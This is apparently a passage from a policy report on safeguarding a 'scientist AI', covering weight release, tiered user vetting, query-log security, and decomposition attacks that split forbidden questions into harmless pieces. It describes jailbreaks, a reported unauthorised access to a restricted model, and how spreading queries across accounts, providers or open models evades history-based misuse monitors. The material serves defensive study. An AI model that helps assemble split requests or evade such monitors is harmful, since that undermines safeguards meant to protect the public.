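LawZero does not appear to have published a policy on releasing weights. Its home page describes auditable predictions and freedom from market pressure, but not who may hold or download the model. LawZero announced Nvidia's gift of computing resources three days after Nvidia and others published the open letter, and that announcement does not mention weights either. The organisation has benefited from openness. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero planned from the start to work with open-source models and then scale up with governments or research institutions.

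LawZero's largest known backers are now governments. LawZero says Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026, far more than the about $35 million it had raised by April. The money makes serious security more affordable, but would not pay for training at the largest scale. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

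Canada and Germany had already named LawZero's field in February as a possible area for cooperation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes an alliance to build up both countries' own AI capacity and reduce "strategic technology dependencies". A government that wants independence needs a copy of the model it can run on its own soil, or at least a share in controlling one. It might favour open weights so that nobody can cut off its access, or oppose them because rivals would get the same model for free.

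Bengio's remarks suggest he favours shared control more than publishing model weights. He warned in 2025 that once open models have dangerous abilities, "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". He also called for the world to treat advanced AI as a global public good, and told Wiblin that one or two companies or governments should not control very powerful AI. He would start with a group of countries that make decisions together.

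Such a group could give each member a copy, but every copy would be another target for thieves, and any member could quietly remove the guardrail from its own. Alternatively, the members could share control of a single well-protected copy by requiring several of them to agree before anyone changes the guardrail or the rules of access. But a member that lost a vote would then have no copy of its own to use, and the country where the machines were located could still seize them.

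LawZero may have to take a position before governments agree on any of this. If its first guardrails go into customers' data centres in 2027, the contracts will determine who may copy the weights, who may retrain them and what happens when a customer leaves. LawZero would do well to publish those terms before the first customer signs.

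## Vetting users, tiered access and query logs

A developer that offers a scientist AI through an interface must decide who may use it and what each user may ask. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that judging only the questions, whoever asks them, suits biology badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, and new threats evade filters. They propose three tiers of checks on users, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

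A scientist AI's guardrail can take the person into account as well as the question, but only if somebody has verified who is asking.

### From application to appeal

Suppose a virologist wants to use a hosted scientist AI to study how a bat virus enters human cells. OpenAI's programmes for biologists already include many of the steps in this example.

1. She shows a government identity document, and the operator links her account to it.
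2. Her university confirms that she works there, and the head of her laboratory takes responsibility for how the laboratory uses the system.
3. She states her purpose and supplies evidence of funding and biosafety approval.
4. The operator assigns her capabilities, such as detailed answers about bat viruses but not about nerve agents.
5. The system logs her questions and its answers.
6. Software flags questions that don't fit her project, and a member of staff asks her about them.
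7. If her explanation is poor, the operator suspends her account while it investigates, and may close it.
8. She can appeal to somebody who had no part in the decision.

An operator could assign capabilities more precisely by adding the virologist's verified project to the context c than by raising the threshold α for trusted users. A higher α would loosen the limits on every subject, so she would also get more answers about nerve agents. With her project in c, the Predictor can take into account that a virologist has no obvious reason to ask about nerve agents.

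Appeals seem to be the least developed step. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page about OpenAI's restricted biology models, the company tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice or contact support. It adds that reapplying does not guarantee approval.

### NTI's four levels

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, has published a fuller scheme for AI tools trained on biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four levels of risk and matches each level to a type of user. The scheme is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop, so it reflects expert judgement rather than results from a trial.

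| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
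| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

At every level above the lowest, the requirements for access through an interface are easier to meet than those for access to the full model, because the operator can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place.

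A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the operator calls them or checks an identity document, and looks for publications, conference talks or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the operator checks grant papers or institutional oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order run more checks on their riskiest orders, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

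Carter and Butchello raise a tool's level if it works across many organisms, can produce designs unknown in nature, or learned from new experimental data. A scientist AI would probably meet at least the first two criteria, which suggests level 4. But its users would include astronomers, who should not need vetting to ask about stars. For a general system, it makes more sense to assign levels to subjects than to the whole tool. Most users would then need few checks, and the operator could reserve the full set of checks for a small part of biology and chemistry. For the most dangerous answers, the operator should probably also ask about the specific project, even though NTI's table requires only a reason from interface users.

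Vetting users properly takes staff. Carter and Butchello warn that developers with few resources or high turnover may struggle to maintain even the simple checks at level 2. They suggest shared platforms that host many tools and verify users for all of them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 invited organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could find flaws in important software. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

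This criterion directs help to where it does the most good, but it doesn't scale. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. OpenAI aimed for a much larger group than this criterion admits. In April 2026 it planned to expand its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

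Anthropic has since moved towards having users apply for access. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, its current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but security teams and life scientists have to apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the previous version, described how Fable sends questions about life sciences research to a less capable Opus model. At that time, only US organisations could use Mythos.

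This arrangement of one set of weights with a different scaffold for each kind of user is close to what a scientist AI would need. It also gives anyone who gets a Mythos account by fraud access to the full model's abilities in that field, subject to whatever safeguards remain.

OpenAI's cyber programme has finer divisions, with standard access, a tier called Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. Red users need separate approval for one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. The extra capabilities stay off until an administrator enables them and the user turns them on for a request, so approving an organisation does not make them available in all its ordinary work.

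For biology, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind in a Discovery tier for everyday work and a Research tier for frontier work. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly even though they have the less capable models, perhaps because it knows less about them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions more detail on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons.

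### How outsiders got into Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

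One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access to guess where the model was located, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group reportedly still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

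Nobody reported a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. But vetting the partner companies did not stop people who got in through a contractor. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also thought China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easy this breach had been.

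A scientist AI's operator should count contractors as users and vet them individually. Every request should require a personal credential, so that knowing the model's location isn't enough to gain access. The operator also has to check its query logs against the list of approved users, because recording an intruder's questions doesn't protect anyone until someone notices the intruder.

### The US order of June 2026

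Governments can also decide who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It described the method as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which it said other public models could also do. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying this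 standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

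The shutdown shows anyone planning a scientist AI the risk of depending on a service that a government can cut off. Some European lawmakers called the American power to do this a "kill switch". LawZero is in Canada and takes money from the Canadian and German governments, so it could face similar pressure from either. If a government orders an operator to exclude users by nationality and the operator can't identify them, it may have to close the service to everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. Those controls could let an operator keep most of its service running under such an order, but they would also make it easier for governments to ask for exclusions by nationality.

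### Four hard cases

A legitimate scientist who turns malicious will pass every check of identity, employer and publications. The guardrail may even help such a person, since it gives verified laboratories some answers that it withholds from strangers. OpenAI makes the employer partly responsible for managing this risk. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require an institution to have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insiders and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

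Colleagues are more likely than a distant company to notice when a scientist's work changes. Relying on colleagues fails if the head of a small laboratory turns malicious, so at least one person responsible for oversight should work outside the laboratory. An operator could also require a second scientist's approval for each of the most dangerous answers, and end access when the project ends.

Stolen accounts are easier to deal with. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a passkey, a secret code stored on a physical device, to keep their extra access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check links a real person to the account, while the passkey protects later logins. A thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password still lacks the device. The passkey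 doesn't help if the owner lends out the account or if malware controls a computer that is already logged in. In those cases, the operator has to notice a change in behaviour, such as a plant geneticist's account starting to ask about toxins at 3 a.m.

An independent researcher may have good reasons to use the system but no institution to vouch for them. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation in place of the usual evidence of a scientific career, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to assess such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic are less flexible. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations and academic laboratories. Anthropic gives free or discounted subscriptions to laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Any researcher may apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but when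 it announced the scheme, biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models.

A scientific society or public library of research could sponsor independent researchers after an interview. It could start them with a narrow project, and the operator could widen their access as they built up a track record. Someone planning an attack could also gain access this way, but would have to spend months doing convincing work under observation.

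The scientist from a rival state is the hardest of the four. Even an honest one may have to hand over results if their government demands them, and a foreign operator may have no reliable way to check their employer. But nationality is weak evidence of a person's intentions, and an outbreak may begin in the rival state, where scientists would be the first to need answers about the new virus. An operator could use NTI's checks, which do not include nationality, for most subjects and share the riskiest work through a joint project, in which a trusted institution elsewhere submits the questions and both sides see the answers. That would be slow, and the rival state might refuse, but it would preserve some cooperation.

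### How many honest users a screen rejects

Even a fairly accurate screen rejects far more honest people than malicious ones, because so few applicants are malicious. Let m be the share of applicants who are malicious, d the share of those whom the screen stops, and f the share of honest applicants it wrongly rejects. Then:

honest users rejected per malicious user stopped = f(1 − m) ÷ (d × m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. A screen stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. It therefore stops nine malicious applicants, lets one in, and rejects about 5,000 honest applicants, or roughly 555 for each malicious one it stops. To reduce that ratio to ten, the screen would have to wrongly reject fewer than one honest applicant in a thousand.

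Appeals reduce the number of honest people wrongly rejected, but they also let in more malicious people and take reviewers' time. Suppose all the rejected applicants appeal, and reviewers admit 90% of the honest ones and, by mistake, 20% of the malicious ones. About 500 honest people remain outside, or 69 for each malicious person kept out, and the expected number of malicious people who get in rises from one to nearly three. If each appeal takes two hours, the reviews take 10,000 hours, more than a year's work for five people.

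Tiers help much more. Suppose only 2,000 of the applicants want dangerous answers, including all ten malicious applicants, and the operator screens only those. The same screen rejects about 100 honest people to stop nine malicious ones, a ratio of 11 to one. The other 98,000 people aren't screened. This works only if the open tier is of little use to an attacker, so the operator has to choose carefully which subjects to restrict.

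The real numbers are unknown, and an operator can't easily estimate d because it may never learn about the people it failed to stop. The count also leaves out malicious people who never apply because they expect a check, and honest people who don't apply because of the paperwork.

### What the logs reveal

An operator needs query logs to investigate misuse, especially to find dangerous projects that someone has split into harmless-looking questions. But a laboratory's logged questions may also reveal which drug target it has chosen and which experiments have failed, perhaps a year before it publishes. The logs may also include unpublished measurements that the laboratory put in the AI's context. Logs from the riskiest tier would themselves be hazardous, because they would collect dangerous answers and the names of people who work on dangerous pathogens in one place.

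Logs are much easier to steal than weights. In the earlier example of a service limited to sending out 5 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte of weights took 200 days. One scientist who asks 100 questions a day, at 6 kilobytes per question and answer, produces 18 megabytes of logs in a month. Under the same limit, a thief could copy them in about five minutes. Logs therefore need their own protection, preferably storage on machines with no connection to the ones that answer questions.

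Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default. It said in its June statement that this had real drawbacks with customers but let it study and respond to jailbreaks. Short retention limits what a thief can take in one visit, but it does little against a thief who stays in the system and copies new entries every day. It also helps an attacker who spreads a project over several months. A scientist AI's operator could delete the text after 30 days and keep only each answer's subject and the guardrail's estimate of the added risk. That would keep a rough warning signal without storing most of the ideas, although the subjects alone might interest a competitor.

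OpenAI has tried to avoid keeping the text at all. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its earlier safety checks for customers with no data retention looked at each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system still needs some record, and OpenAI requires customers to provide storage that they control.

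Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing this autumn, works in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the logs sit in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated checks run on the logs there. If a person needs to review them, the customer does so by default, not Anthropic.

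This protects a company's secrets from Anthropic, but it is less suitable when the customer is the suspect. The head of a small laboratory could be both the person misusing the system and the person reviewing the log, and might delete the evidence. The operator can guard against deletion by keeping a hash of each entry, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals almost nothing about the entry, but it no longer matches if somebody changes the text. Missing or altered entries would then show up in an audit, though the operator could not recover them.

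For the riskiest tier, it seems better to have an independent custodian, such as a group of universities, store the query logs in encrypted form. Reading them would require one key from the custodian and another from the operator. The operator would have to give a specific reason to open a user's log, and the user would be told afterwards unless that would harm an investigation. Automated checks would have to run before encryption or inside protected hardware. The custodian would become a target for thieves, and its location matters because it would have to obey the courts of its own country. Requiring two keys would also slow down urgent investigations, which is a reason to let the operator suspend an account before anyone reads its log.

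### Fairness

Carter and Butchello recognise that the usual evidence that a user is legitimate favours established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. But they argue that publishing a model doesn't make it accessible to everyone, since many researchers lack the computers and expertise to run it. A free, simple interface could reach more of them than a download would, even if users had to pass some checks.

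Clear rules would also help. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans to define objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access to its AI tools. Objective criteria can still be unfair if they require things only rich universities have, such as a biosafety office, so operators should accept other evidence of the same facts.

A scientist AI could also deny answers to an honest person because of what others from the same country have done, even if its estimate of harm is well calibrated. The Predictor should use all the evidence in its context c, so if c contains a user's nationality or university, it will use whatever link the data suggest between those facts and past attacks. Training the Predictor to ignore that link would push it towards false probabilities. The designers can instead leave nationality and institutional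 prestige out of c and accept slightly less accurate estimates of harm, but the Predictor may still guess these facts from the language or subject of a question.

### Private gatekeeping

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence and security institute, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. AI companies' current terms give users little protection. OpenAI, for example, may suspend a biology customer "in its sole discretion" without a refund. A company that controls access to an important scientific tool could use such a power against a critic or competitor, and an outsider would have trouble proving it.

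An operator that suspects an attack needs to act quickly and can justify suspending a user immediately, but the suspension should still be open to review. Anthropic said in June that a government's power to block a model should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company's decision about a scientist's access ought to meet the same standard. LawZero could publish its criteria, give written reasons within a fixed time and send appeals to a panel of scientists from several countries. It would have to keep some of its fraud checks secret, or forgers would learn how to pass them.

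Letting a government make the decisions instead would not necessarily be fairer. RUSI notes that developers without a common standard have to negotiate with governments one at a time, and a company already in dispute with its government has little power to refuse. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists fear funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests if they identify themselves. Another concern was that international users may not trust a platform run by the US government.

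### Academic incentives

Academic careers depend on publishing, and most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. A university group that restricts a risky model may therefore have fewer places to publish. Several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with journals over what they had to release. Journals can make exceptions. For a study in *Science* on how AI-designed sequences might evade the screening of DNA orders, Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools. NTI also wants funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access responsibly, which would compensate them for the extra work.

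Users can also benefit from restricted access, since a laboratory in the top tier can finish a project while a rival is still waiting for approval. If senior professors act as sponsors, they may favour their own students and keep competitors out. Sponsors should therefore only confirm facts, such as employment and biosafety approval, and leave the decision to the operator. The operator could also set a deadline for every application and publish the average wait by country and type of institution, so that everyone, including funders, can see whether particular groups face long waits.

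## Dangerous questions split into harmless ones

A person who wants an answer that the guardrail would withhold can ask for pieces of it instead, a technique researchers call decomposition. Each piece may be ordinary knowledge that honest users often need, so the system has good reason to release it. The danger comes from combining the pieces, which the person does outside the system.

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code, and a system refuses to reveal it but answers yes-or-no questions about it. Learning that the code is even still leaves 5,000 possibilities, and nobody would call that answer a disclosure. But the answers to fourteen well-chosen questions are enough to identify the code.

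A scientist AI is especially exposed to this, because it is built to give reliable answers to narrow factual questions.

### A Predictor without a memory

Bengio and colleagues count the Predictor's lack of memory between queries, which they call statelessness, as a protection against misalignment. But it also makes misuse harder to prevent, because the Predictor alone cannot connect the latest question with earlier ones.

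The scaffold can add a record of earlier questions to the context c, but Bengio and colleagues make this optional. With the history in c, the guardrail estimates how much an answer adds to the answers the user already has. In the puzzle, at most two codes remain after thirteen good questions. A guardrail with the history could detect that the next answer would reveal the code, while one without it would treat the question as harmless.

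The design limits query length, so several years of a laboratory's questions would not all fit in one query. The scaffold would have to select or summarise them, and might leave out one needed to recognise the danger.

### Fifty acceptable answers

The threshold α applies to single answers, while the safety theorem's limit on added risk, A_safe, covers the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues concede that the risk from many individually acceptable answers could add up to more than A_safe.

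Suppose the chance of some harm is 1 in 10,000, α is 0.1, and the system releases 50 answers that each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1. If the increases add, the total approaches 5:

logit(0.0001) + 50 × 0.1 = −9.21 + 5 = −4.21

That is a probability of about 1.5%. Each answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, but together they multiply them by almost 150.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to stay within A_safe. The first is to give every answer a fixed share of the total allowed increase. A total of 0.5 over 50 answers allows 0.01 each, and the final probability would be at most about 1.65 in 10,000. The second is a running budget, from which the scaffold subtracts each answer's increase. One important answer could then use 0.3, leaving 0.2 for the other 49. The running budget should suit research better, because most scientific answers add almost nothing to the risk and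 would leave most of a fixed share unused.

Either method needs very precise estimates of harm. An increase of 0.01 is a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000. If the Predictor's estimates are often off by 0.05, a fixed share of 0.01 would block many harmless answers and let some risky ones through. Errors in one direction also add up. If the Predictor underestimates each of 50 increases by 0.02, the total is 1 too low, twice the whole allowance.

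The paper leaves open when a budget should reset. People don't forget what they have learned, so a budget of 0.5 that renews every year gives a patient person a total of 5 over ten years. It would be safer to renew a budget only after someone has reviewed the project.

### Why adding is an assumption

Increases that the guardrail measures separately may not add up to the true total. If two answers overlap, the second adds little, and the sum is too high. The sum can also be too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose the owner of the safe picks a random four-digit number and writes down that number and the difference between it and the code. Either number alone reveals nothing, but together they reveal the code. A guardrail that judged each answer alone would record an increase of zero for both, and a budget that added those increases would also record zero.

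Adding works if each increase takes account of everything released before. Let L₀ be the log-odds of harm if the system answers nothing, and Lₖ the log-odds if it releases the first k answers and then stops. Then

L₅₀ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (L₅₀ − L₄₉)

because the terms in between cancel. A budget therefore needs the full history in c. It also needs a slightly different comparison from the guardrail's, which assumes that the system goes on answering other questions as usual, whether or not it releases this one. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to establish how the increases from single answers relate to the total.

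*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a running budget of this kind to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. At each token, it limits how far the model's output may diverge from a reference model's and carries any unused allowance forward, so the total provably stays within the budget. That method can calculate exactly how much of the budget each step uses from the two models' probabilities, but a scientist AI would have to estimate what people will do with an answer.

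### Who should hold the budget

Separate budgets for each user can limit the risk from the whole service, provided that users don't pool their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 users has a one in a billion chance of causing the harm, and that each budget lets the log-odds of that user causing it rise by at most 0.5. Each user's chance then rises to at most 1.65 in a billion, and the chance that any of them causes the harm rises by the same factor, from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1.65 in 100,000. But if ten users work together and the effects add, their budgets total 5, and the group's odds of causing the harm can rise almost 150-fold.

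Colleagues in a laboratory share results all the time, so a budget for each person makes little sense there. The laboratory could have one budget for each project, which would count everything its members learn. A budget for a whole university would be too broad, since one busy group could use it up.

A single budget for the entire service would also cover users who secretly cooperate, but one user could exhaust it, by accident or on purpose, and shut every other scientist out of a subject. The best arrangement is probably a firm budget for each project and a running total for the service, with an alert to staff when the total rises unusually fast. The operator needs this total anyway, because A_safe applies to the whole deployment.

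### What a series of answers gives away

Filters usually judge whether a single output is forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer a series of permitted outputs brings someone to a forbidden answer. If p is the person's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange and p′ the confidence afterwards, then

leakage = p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p)

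The first factor makes the score higher when someone ends up nearly certain. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, although both are ninefold increases.

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting dangerous questions into harmless ones, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Small language models asked a larger, filtered model for related pieces of information. In biology, they gained about twice as much by this measure as with a well-known jailbreaking method, and the filters flagged them less often.

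The theory also gives a limit on the total. Suppose a filter cannot take earlier questions into account and allows an expected leakage of at most ε from any one exchange. After k exchanges, the expected leakage is at most

kε + D

where D depends on how closely the answers are related to one another. With the two numbers that reveal the safe's code, ε is zero and the whole leak is in D. D disappears under some conditions, for example if the answers are independent of one another given what the person is trying to learn. A scientist AI could rarely count on that, because scientific facts are closely connected.

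Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that meets such a limit by answering a random fraction of questions and returning a blank for the rest. Suppose the worst single answer would leak 1 unit, D is zero, and the operator allows a total leak of 0.5 units over 50 questions. Each exchange can then leak at most 0.01 units, so the system can answer only one question in a hundred, and honest users also lose 99% of the value.

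A guardrail that picks out dangerous questions is far more useful than one that blanks answers at random, but its refusals show which questions are dangerous. Random blanks don't reveal this, because every question has the same chance of getting one.

Any filter that limits leakage inevitably makes the AI less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user can learn a lot through such a filter only if the user's subject differs enough from the dangerous one, or if the answers would lead a malicious user towards harmless conclusions. A virologist could therefore lose a great deal, while an astronomer would lose little.

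The problem may grow as models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that as answers to permitted questions get better, what people assemble from them can become more accurate, including the parts with harmful uses. The paper adds that the risk need not rise if the necessary ingredients are missing. A Predictor is meant to become steadily more accurate, so a fixed list of forbidden questions would probably protect less over time.

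### The comparison with privacy budgets

Statisticians faced a similar problem with confidential records. An analyst might ask for the total pay of a ten-person department, then for the total without one of them. Each answer is only a total, but the difference between them is that person's salary. Glukhov and colleagues recall that removing names from data failed for a similar reason, because people could still be identified by combining other details.

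Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answers, so no single person's record can change them much. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and these losses add up in a known way, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

A risk budget can add up risk across questions the way differential privacy adds up privacy loss, but it can't provide much of the same guarantee. Differential privacy works by adding noise, and a little noise can hide one person's salary while hardly changing an average over thousands of people. Whether a reaction works is a single fact, so enough noise to hide it from a poisoner would also hide it from a chemist. That noise would also spoil the calibration that makes a Predictor useful. Statisticians can calculate the privacy loss from the noise they add, while the guardrail has only the Predictor's estimate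 of harm.

### How well monitors of whole histories work

In tests, monitors that read a whole history catch more than those that read one message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used language models to monitor simulated conversations in which a user split a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied hacking exercises split between accounts. Its monitor groups similar conversations from different users and has a language model review a group when enough suspicion builds up.

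| Test | What the monitor reads | Misuse caught | Honest conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One message | 78% | At most 10% |
| The same | The conversation so far | 96% | At most 10% |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 honest conversations per harmful one | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| The same | Related conversations from many accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| The same, 100 honest conversations per harmful one | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
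| The same | Related conversations from many accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The two studies set different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In the second study, the advantage of reading across accounts shrank as honest traffic grew, and a real service would have far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one.

Even the lower false-alarm rates are a burden. If a monitor wrongly flags 1.5% of honest conversations and its errors are independent, a scientist who has 100 conversations a year has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look or a polite question rather than automatic suspension.

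Raising an alarm at the right time is harder than detecting a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the AI's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor on this measure succeeded in half of the harmful conversations, and the one that detected 96% of them succeeded in 17%. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that was not itself harmful. An early alarm could still prevent harm, but the operator would have to judge a user who may have asked only what an honest researcher would ask.

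A user's history also has to be short enough for the monitor to read. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions, out of as many as 400, and had a language model judge them together. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Judging users by their stored questions rather than judging single questions raised a large model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms rose considerably when harmful users also asked many ordinary questions, as nearly every working scientist does.

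A scientist AI's scaffold could use the same method to choose which earlier questions to include in c. It would have to include some that look innocent, because neither number in the safe example would look suspicious on its own.

None of these tests used a scientist AI, which may be harder to monitor because a Predictor's log shows only what somebody wanted to know, whereas an agent's log shows what it did. Pramod and colleagues add that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. In the 2026 hacking study, six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. The monitor improved as a result, but Brown and colleagues still conclude that it "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem.

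### Several accounts, several providers and open models

A budget or history tied to one account fails if a group spreads its questions over many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examines what a provider can learn from the questions alone when payment and network records don't link the accounts. The study is about model copying, but a provider looking for a dangerous project would face much the same task. A group stands out only if its questions are more distinctive than those of the most distinctive honest group in the same week.

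On real chat records with 50 simulated accomplices added, Khilar's monitors caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the accomplices made up at least 14% of the accounts being compared. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Fifty accomplices among 100,000 users would be 0.05%. A dangerous project might also need far fewer questions than copying a model does, which would leave less to detect.

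Vetting makes it harder to split a dangerous question across accounts, because each extra account needs a convincing person and institution behind it. It can also give monitors some known accounts from which to find the rest of a group. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a group's accounts, it found nearly all the others, although the test relied on knowing the group's size and on an alarm threshold set with hindsight.

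A bigger gap is that a person can spread questions across several providers. If five services each give that person a budget of 0.5 and the effects add, the total is 2.5, enough to multiply the odds by about 12. Providers could share warnings about suspicious users, but they would need to recognise the same person on each service, and scientists might reasonably object to competing companies sharing information about their research. Sharing only confirmed cases of misuse would be easier to justify, but it would come too late to enforce a common budget.

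No provider can monitor an open model that someone runs at home. Brown and colleagues (2025) combined a weak open model with stronger, guarded ones. On 50 difficult biology questions, the open model alone did little better than guessing. GPT-5 got about 1% right when asked directly, mainly because it refused. Together, the two models got about half right. The company running the guarded model would see only part of the project, and that part might look ordinary.

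A scientist AI's guardrail should therefore account for open models when it estimates harm. If people can easily get most of the pieces elsewhere, the one missing piece is more dangerous than it appears from the user's history alone. A Predictor could take this into account if its data described what open models can do, but it could not know which pieces a particular user already had.

### When honest research looks the same

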